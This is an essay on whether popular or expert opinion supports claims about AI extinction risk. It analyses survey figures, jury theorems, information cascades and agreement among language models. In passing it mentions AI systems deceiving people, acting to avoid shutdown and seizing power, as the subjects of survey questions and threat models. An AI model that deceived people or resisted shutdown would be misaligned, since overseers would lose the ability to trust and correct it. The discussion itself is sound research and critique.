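# The appeal to popularity (argumentum ad populum) and the citing of expert consensus on AI risk

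## When is it a mistake to argue from what most people believe?

An appeal to popularity, or *argumentum ad populum*, is an argument that a claim is true because many people believe it. Logic textbooks class it as a fallacy, a common pattern of bad reasoning. Yet people rely on the opinions of others all the time, often sensibly, as almost everyone does in accepting that smoking causes cancer without having personally checked.

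Appeals to what most people or most experts believe are common in the debate over AI risk, the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a disaster of similar size. Those who take the risk seriously often cite a survey figure that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. Others often reply that most researchers are not worried. People also cite open letters, opinion polls and official panels for the same purpose. Whether such a citation is evidence depends on the group it cites. Logicians and economists, who did not have AI in mind, worked out most of what matters about groups.

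### The argument and its neighbors

In *The people want it*, the argumentation theorist Henrike Jansen (2020) surveys the scholarship and gives the argument's simplest form, taken from David Godden: group S widely holds that p; therefore p is true. The standard objection is that popularity cannot guarantee truth. Textbooks illustrate it with the long-lived belief that the earth was flat, or with the popularity of Hitler's ideas. Some, such as Trudy Govier, go further and hold that a belief's popularity is irrelevant to whether it is rational to accept it.

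The Latin name is also used for appeals to a crowd's emotions. Irving Copi and Carl Cohen's textbook describes speech "calculated to excite enthusiasm, excitement, anger or hate" in an audience, which other authors label mob appeal. This differs from an appeal to popularity, because a speaker can stir up a crowd without claiming that anybody already agrees, and someone can appeal to popularity by citing poll results without any emotion.

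An appeal to authority argues that a claim is true because someone treated as an expert asserts it. One expert is enough, since the argument relies on the person's standing rather than on how many people agree. "Most AI researchers think so" relies on both standing and numbers. It is weaker than a claim of expert consensus, which requires nearly everyone qualified to judge the claim to agree on it, because "most" could mean a bare majority in a divided field.

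It is also a mistake to hold a view false because it is popular. *Ad populum arguments in a political context* (Jansen, 2018) reports that Copi and Cohen quote Bertrand Russell's remark that most of mankind is silly and so "a wide-spread belief is more likely to be foolish than sensible". Taken as a serious argument, the remark assumes that people are wrong more often than right on the question at hand, which needs as much support as the opposite assumption.

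### Walton's defense and the replies to it

The most prominent dissenter from the textbook view is the logician Douglas Walton, who published a monograph on the appeal to popularity in 1999. He complained that textbooks judged the argument by one-line examples stripped of their context. In one of his own examples, a traveler in an unfamiliar train station follows the crowd to find the exit, because the people look like locals and locals probably know the way. Walton sets out the reasoning as follows: everybody in group G accepts A; G is in a special position to know whether A is true; therefore A is plausibly true. He calls an argument that includes the second premise "bolstered". He considers the argument weak without that premise, but acceptable for the time being if the claim is uncontroversial and accepting it lets a discussion move on.

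Godden replied in 2008 that the added premise is what supports the conclusion. If the traveler is right to follow the crowd, it is because its members know the station, so Walton has given no support to the basic form. Jansen agrees with him about factual claims. She finds it reasonable, for example, to cite the large majority of climate scientists who accept global warming, because they are experts who base their conclusions on research.

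The two sides disagree partly over what to count as the argument, but they are closer than they sound. Both accept that popularity supports a claim only when there is some reason to trust the group. But Godden's reply makes it seem that the number of people who believe a claim adds no support, when it can. For example, forty locals walking the same way are a better guide than one, who might just be heading for the café.

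Ulrike Hahn and Jos Hornikx (2016) offer a way to say how much better, using probability theory. Their approach compares two quantities: how likely the belief would be to become popular if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose a doubter gives a claim a 40% chance of being true. Suppose also that the belief would have caught on with probability 66% if true and 33% if false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

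(0.4 × 0.66) / (0.4 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.33) ≈ 0.57.

Suppose a doubter thinks a belief has a 40% chance of being true, and the belief is twice as likely to become popular if it is true as if it is false. Learning that it is popular should then raise the doubter's estimate to 57%. If the belief would have caught on equally well whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 40%, however large the majority.

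### What a poll of the public can prove

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) reported that 86% of American adults polled supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. Of those polled, 73% were very or somewhat concerned about future AI systems that could threaten human survival.

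The 86% is good evidence about what Americans want, because the question was about what they want. It does not show that independent standards would make AI safer. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair distinguish majority opinion as a procedure for making decisions from majority opinion as a criterion of truth. A citizen can accept a vote as binding and still think the majority was wrong.

It is less clear how far a politician may rely on such a figure in debate, and Jansen has changed her view on this. In the 2018 paper she concluded that popular support is a weak reason for a policy but not a fallacious one. Two years later she judged the same appeal unreasonable, because it works as a trump card that lets the speaker avoid debating the merits. Her earlier verdict seems better for a case like this, provided the speaker also gives substantive reasons.

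The 73% is much further from settling a technical fact. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may reasonably be very concerned. Even if all of them firmly believed that AI will be able to wipe out humanity, what matters on Hahn and Hornikx's approach is how different the poll would have looked if future AI were going to be harmless. It would probably have looked much the same, because nobody can inspect systems that do not exist yet and most respondents depend on what they hear from others. That September, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly warning of the dangers and calling for a slowdown. To the extent that the public was repeating those warnings, the evidence lies in whatever grounds the company heads had for them.

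The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tested American adults on what AI can do. Just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly assessed its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. These results call for some caution, because the abilities are contested and a campaign group scored the answers. Still, the questions were about existing technology, and forecasting future systems is harder.

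Walton also warned that the premise that most people believe p is only as reliable as the poll's sample and wording. Two American polls from 2026 illustrate the problem. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September, and according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17% called it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Yet in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The samples and dates differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but a person can consistently believe there is "at least a moderate risk" without believing that extinction is "likely".

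The wishes people express also depend on a poll's wording, some more than others. The Politico poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted to slow down. Support for oversight varies less between polls. Quinnipiac's figure was 86%, and in an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

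### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best argument for trusting majority opinion comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* applies the theorem to a group choosing between two answers, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently of one another, then a larger group's majority is more likely to be right.

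Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little better than any one of them. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority right, group of 3 | Group of 11 | Group of 101 |
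|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The top row shows why the theorem is appealing. When 101 people are each not much better than a coin toss, their majority is almost always right. In the bottom row, each voter is right only 40% of the time, so adding voters makes the group worse, and with 101 of them the majority is almost always wrong. Russell's joke would be sound advice only in that case. The middle row shows that when voters are barely better than chance, it takes a very large group to make the majority much more reliable than a single voter.

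The theorem is of limited use on AI risk because it covers a choice between two answers, whereas surveys on extinction usually ask for a probability. It also takes the voters' accuracy as given, and we can't measure accuracy at forecasting human extinction from past results, as we can for weather forecasts.

The assumption of independence causes still more trouble. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and blame it for the theorem's misleading conclusion that a big enough crowd cannot err. They prove a replacement that has weaker premises and the more modest conclusion that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". For example, suppose that all 101 voters rely on the same report, which is misleading one time in ten, and that they all go wrong when it is. Their majority cannot then be right more than 90% of the time, and adding a hundred thousand readers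 of the same report would not raise that limit.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, add that independence and competence are in tension. Experts become competent largely by studying the same data, learning the same methods and arguing with one another, which also makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. So independence among experts is a matter of degree, and complete independence would be a bad sign, since it would suggest that they had never read each other's work.

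### What happens when people copy

People's beliefs may not be independent, because they share evidence or because they copy one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard model of copying. In an information cascade, it makes sense for people who have seen what others chose to make the same choice, whatever their own information suggests.

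In a simple version, people choose one after another between two answers, A and B. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. Each hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

The first person follows their clue. The second does too, because a clue that conflicts with the first answer only produces a tie. If both say A, the third person can infer that both clues pointed to A. Even if the third person's own clue points to B, A still leads two to one, so they say A regardless. The fourth person can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third answer. They face the same count and also say A, as does everyone after them. If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

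Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9; otherwise they disagree and the process begins again. The eventual cascade is therefore wrong with probability 1/9 divided by 5/9, or one in five, however many people join. On average the cascade starts after fewer than four people have answered, and later agreement adds no information.

If 101 people with clues of this quality voted in separate rooms, their majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A majority of five such people would be right 79% of the time. A cascade is right 80% of the time, so a unanimous crowd of a thousand can be about as reliable as a majority of five people voting separately. Each person in the crowd made the best use of what they could see, but the group's verdict still reflected very little of what its members knew.

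In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review three decades of work and note that watching others can also pool information efficiently. They add that mass behavior of this kind can be fragile. In the simple version above, the crowd relies on only two clues, so it has little reason to resist new public evidence.

AI researchers could copy one another's estimates, since they read each other's papers and may have seen earlier survey results before answering a new survey. But when 1,321 of them gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Answers would not vary this much if the whole field had herded onto one number. The spread is weaker evidence against herding within smaller groups, where people may take their estimates from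 teachers, colleagues or employers. A better test would be to show earlier results to a random half of the respondents and see whether this changes their answers.

### Agreement among 241 language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), published in November, uses those researchers' answers as its human benchmark. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of human writing. Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey's question word for word, five times each. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large as that of the models' answers.

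Kauk rejects a naive reading of Condorcet that would treat the models as a large panel in striking agreement, because their answers are not independent judgments. The answers likely echo the models' training data, including published expert polls, and the choices developers made in aligning the models. Several of the results fit this account. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Giving them more time to reason barely changed their estimates, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones.

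The models may be doing more than echoing published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 7% at the low end of the price range and about 13% at the high end. The models also didn't simply repeat an average from the survey that their question came from, in which the researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. However, 10% is the number in the much-repeated headline about half of AI researchers. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates, which would show how much of the agreement comes from those estimates.

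Someone who asks three chatbots about extinction and hears "about 10%" each time has probably heard something closer to one opinion than to three. As Kauk points out, the models may also convey to their users a consensus that does not exist among humans.

### Four tests

A claim can be true even when an appeal to popularity or expert consensus fails to support it, but it then needs support other than a count of who believes it. How much weight that count deserves depends on the answers to four questions, which apply equally whether experts are said to be alarmed or calm about AI risk.

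1. Who was asked? A majority of those who answered a survey or signed a letter may not be a majority of the group that the headline names.
2. What exactly did they agree on? "AI could threaten humanity", "extinction is likely" and "governments should set standards" are separate propositions, and support for one does not transfer to the others.
3. Are they competent on that question? Skill at building AI systems is not automatically skill at forecasting what those systems will do to the world, and below a certain level of competence larger numbers make matters worse.
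4. Did they judge independently? Where people drew on the same source or followed one another, the number of separate judgments is smaller than the number of people, sometimes very much smaller.

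## Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

Writers cited polls of AI experts as evidence of danger long before most people had used a chatbot. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early and much-cited poll in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that respondents saw about a one in three chance that the arrival of machines at or above human level would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

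The survey went to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Only 170 (31%) replied. Participants in the general intelligence conferences sent 72 of the replies, and the most-cited authors sent only 29. People who attend a conference on human-level AI probably take the prospect more seriously than their colleagues do, so the result is weak evidence about AI researchers as a whole. "Bad" also covers many outcomes less severe than extinction.

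### Where the sentence came from

In 2023, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, both told large audiences that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

The figure comes from the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which a small research project called AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) contains the results of this round and the next.

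Two of the 2022 results fit the claim. When 162 people were asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", their median answer was 10%, which means that at least half of them said 10% or more. On a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A third result fits less well, because another 149 people were asked the first question without the words about control, and their median answer was 5%.

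Critics pointed out that only 162 people answered this question, just under 4% of the 4,271 contacted, and said that the half who saw a 10% chance of extinction were only half of that 4%. This argument conflates two reasons an answer might be missing. Most of the 4,271 never took the survey, which is a real problem. But most of the 738 who did take it never saw this question, because AI Impacts assigned question versions at random to fit more of them into a short survey. Random assignment doesn't favor worried people, so it only makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, a share near one half could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

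Random assignment does not correct for people who quit partway. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, the project's leader Katja Grace replies that 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. That is a good answer for 2023, but only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, and the extinction questions come near the end. If bored or irritated skeptics left early, the 2022 figures, which made the claim famous, are somewhat too high.

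### The 2023 round

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with a much larger pool, writing to around 20,000 people who had published in at least one of six leading venues. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. All respondents got the question about long-run effects, and nearly all also got one of three versions of the extinction question.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
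|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of human-level AI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

So "half" is right for the question about control, close for the general question, and too high for the other two. On the long-run question, the only one of the four that the whole sample received, the share fell ten points from 2022. ChatGPT's release and two heavily publicized warnings, including the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, came between the rounds, so if researchers had been copying the alarm around them, their estimates should have risen. The wider pool does not seem to explain the fall, since authors from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

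The table also shows a higher median in both rounds for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI by any route, although the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. The gap between 47% and 51% could be chance, but naming a cause may also make an outcome easier to imagine and so raise estimates.

### What a median of 5% means

The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%, because the 60% answer makes up most of the total. The real answers are skewed the same way, with many near zero and a long tail of high ones. The median better describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how high the high answers are.

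Neither number is the share of researchers who expect extinction. A researcher who answers 5% thinks there is a 95% chance that it will not happen, and one who answers 10% still thinks it very unlikely. Under the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Gizmodo told readers that leading AI scientists put a 5% chance on AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median of the scientists' separate answers, not a figure they agreed on. The question that mentioned control had a median of 10%, and neither question was about extinction alone.

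### The same data, the opposite headline

Someone who wanted to reassure the public could use the same survey. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstanding AI research, 44% said "to a large extent" and 11% said "almost entirely". The claim that most AI researchers are optimistic and think the fears are largely a misunderstanding would be about as accurate as the claim that half of them see a 10% chance of extinction.

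The two headlines are compatible because most respondents were unsure, and a person can expect things to go well while still seeing a real chance of disaster. Among the 68% who leaned toward good outcomes, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. Among those who leaned toward bad outcomes, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

The 55% who blamed misunderstanding are harder to interpret, since respondents weren't told which people or which concerns the question meant. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. A researcher might think the public's fear of vengeful robots is silly but still worry about something else. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on making AI safe.

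### Would the other 85% have said the same?

A commenter under Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that, with a 15% response rate, the survey may have missed researchers who were not worried about AI and did not bother to open it. This would be non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not.

The survey figures alone cannot rule out non-response bias. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower probability, to 92%, if they all would have given at least 10%. For that share to be 25%, about one in five non-respondents would have to hold the view, compared with nearly one in two respondents. That difference would be large but conceivable.

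Part of the reply is that a 15% response rate is normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A University College London survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. This shows that AI Impacts did a competent job, but a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal.

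The survey's design is more reassuring. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and respondents were paid around $50, which gave people with little interest in the topic a reason to take part. People could look at three pages of questions before having to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering anything. AI Impacts also compared response rates across groups. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or similar disempowerment, so their lower response rate reduces the overall estimate.

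An influx of respondents already worried about AI cannot have produced the overall median of 5%. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, and only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

This supports the 5% median, but the popular claim is about 10%. And while it rules out too many activists among the respondents, there may still have been too few scoffers. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and in 2024 she gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Of the twelve who used it, two gave reasons related to what they expected such research to lead to. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to tell us much about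 why people declined.

A public event on AI risk at Harvard illustrates how far self-selection can move a result. The audience answered an adapted version of the general question before the talks, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in wording, answer format and date. Selection can also favor optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of researchers like this one may contain too many who are optimistic about the field's potential.

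The 5% median is probably not seriously inflated. The share giving 10% or more is less certain, because if unconcerned researchers were moderately underrepresented among respondents, the reported share could be several points too high without anyone noticing.

### How much depends on the wording?

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The ESPAI may contain a large one. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

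Wording may not account for the whole 69-year gap. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the version about occupations first made them think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. But another comparison also suggests that wording affects the answers. People asked for the year for a given probability put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while people asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answer to any one question may not be an accurate guide.

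The extinction questions look steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% across all four. However, all four asked for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different format would change the answers. A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that it could change them greatly. They asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others'. Six orders of magnitude below 5% is 1 in 20 million.

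If AI researchers respond the same way, a median of 5% means very little. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be clumsy attempts to express a tiny number. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably encountered other small probabilities, gave answers similar to the others' or slightly higher.

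These replies are a good answer to the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it badly. They are a weaker answer if respondents had no number in mind and made one up on the spot, because their answers would then depend on whether they saw a scale from 0 to 100 or a list of freak accidents. It isn't obvious which format gets closer to what people believe, and lightning may be a poor guide to the risks of a new technology. Giving the "1 in X" version to a random subset of AI researchers would show whether the effect carries over to them. For now, the experiment is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but a weaker reason to think that researchers consider the risk negligible.

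### What were they imagining, and who was asking?

Critics quoted in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. The objection has some merit, but the survey did not focus on extinction. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

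A related complaint is that the general question names no mechanism. One respondent might be thinking of a machine that seizes power, another of terrorists with an engineered virus, and a third of a slow slide into irrelevance. If each answered 5%, they would be estimating different things. Some evidence suggests that this happened. Of eleven traits that advanced AI might have by 2043, the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not. Yet 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools was cause for substantial or extreme concern. The total probability can still be meaningful when people disagree about the route, just as doctors can agree that a patient is in danger without agreeing on the diagnosis. But agreement on the total doesn't support any particular account of how AI would kill everyone.

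Grace concedes that the question covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and that nobody knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. This is a more serious problem for the popular sentence, because anyone who shortens the question to "extinction" is reporting an answer to a question that wasn't in the survey.

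Other critics question the organizers' impartiality. AI Impacts has connections to people who work on existential risk from AI, and the work was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have a strong interest in that risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. In 2022 she also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she does not describe this as a careful experiment.

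None of this would reveal a bias that the organizers and funders simply share, which would be more likely to affect which questions were asked than how the answers were counted. Readers can check for such a bias because the full questions and anonymized data are public. The paper also went through peer review, and it reports the optimistic findings as prominently as the frightening ones. The connections are still a reason to read the questions closely.

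### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has since released the 2024 round. The overview, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The overview gives no percentage for extinction, so it doesn't replace the 2023 figures.

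A different survey made news on November 7, 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but the two figures can show a change in opinion only if the surveys used the same question and comparable samples. Without knowing who ran the new survey, whom they invited, how many replied and what options they offered, a reader should give the new figure little weight. It also measures support for a policy, and a researcher can want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or job losses while thinking extinction very improbable.

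### A wording that the data support

An accurate version of the claim is that, in a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Of those invited, 15% responded.

That is too long for a speech. To shorten it, a speaker would do better to change the number than to drop the qualifications, and say that most AI researchers who answered the survey saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This holds for all four questions in 2023, and the median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject was also 5%.

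## Do most AI researchers dismiss the risk, and whose estimate should count?

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He based this on a poll of AAAI Fellows, distinguished researchers recognized by the field's main scholarly association. He asked just under 200 of them when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, meaning machines much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field.

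AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that standard, 92.5% of respondents agreed with him, and he concluded that few experts believe AI threatens humanity.

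Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, who is well known for worrying about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted him as unworried. They wrote that by the same reasoning we should ignore climate change.

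They were right about this, though their own counter-evidence was thin. They cited Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which more than half of just 29 highly cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Etzioni's poll does show that 20 of his 80 respondents thought superintelligence would never arrive and so presumably did not fear it. In a published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not defend the inference from "far away" to "no threat".

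### One worry per researcher

A much larger survey now supports the claim that researchers are unconcerned. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that a University College London team collected in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk.

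Ananya Karanam, who did most of the work of sorting the survey's answers into categories, says in the subtitle of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey "suggests not". But the question asked for people's greatest worry, so the answers cannot show how many researchers consider existential risk a lesser one. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6% of respondents. If leaving out a danger meant dismissing it, about nine in ten researchers would be dismissing malicious use too.

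The result is compatible with the ESPAI's median of 5% because the two surveys measure different things. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and is almost certain that AI-made misinformation is already doing harm, could naturally name misinformation when asked for one worry.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count, since 4.0% named the problem of aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control, and smaller groups named advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so these shares may overlap, but together they cover at most 12% of respondents. Karanam herself says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

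Still, the result should trouble anyone who takes the 5% at face value. If researchers believe there is a 5% chance that everyone dies, one might expect more than a few percent of them to mention it first. Perhaps people worry most about what is near and vivid, or perhaps many ESPAI respondents gave a number that plays little part in how they think about their work. The UCL survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does suggest that extinction is not on most researchers' minds.

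Most of them aren't pessimistic about AI either. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

### Do the skeptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey, asked about concern directly. It collected 111 responses from graduate students, published authors and other AI professionals, about 10% of those contacted. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but a writer on either side could cite only the figure that supports their case.

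Severin Field also asked respondents how well they knew terms from AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. Another 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

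This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Nor does knowing a field's terms show that its claims are true, since astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do. Field's own experiment offers little support for his explanation. He had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and found no significant change in their opinions. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and 24 of the 111 respondents had dropped out by then.

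The survey shows that publishing in machine learning does not make someone familiar with the arguments about extinction. However, the respondents most worried about AI knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods.

### Five groups and five estimates

Neither alarm nor dismissal describes AI researchers well, so it matters whose estimate people quote. The table compares median answers from five groups. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, but usually no special knowledge of the subject.

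| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| ESPAI authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no date given | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
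| Audience at a Harvard event, before the talks | March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | About 50% |

The tournament medians come from a summary in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The highest figure in the table is about 130 times the lowest, partly because the questions differ. The tournament figures cover only extinction, and including permanent disempowerment can raise an estimate a great deal. One person at the February 2026 meeting, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The first and last rows are also four years apart, a period of rapid progress in AI.

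Selection probably explains much of the rest. The 25% comes from 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk, most of whom had presumably decided the danger was serious before choosing their careers. One critic complained that the organizers invite people partly because they share certain views, give them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then poll them. The Harvard audience was also self-selected, since its members had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

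Some alarming figures do not belong in the table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, and a loss of that size would not threaten humanity's survival.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

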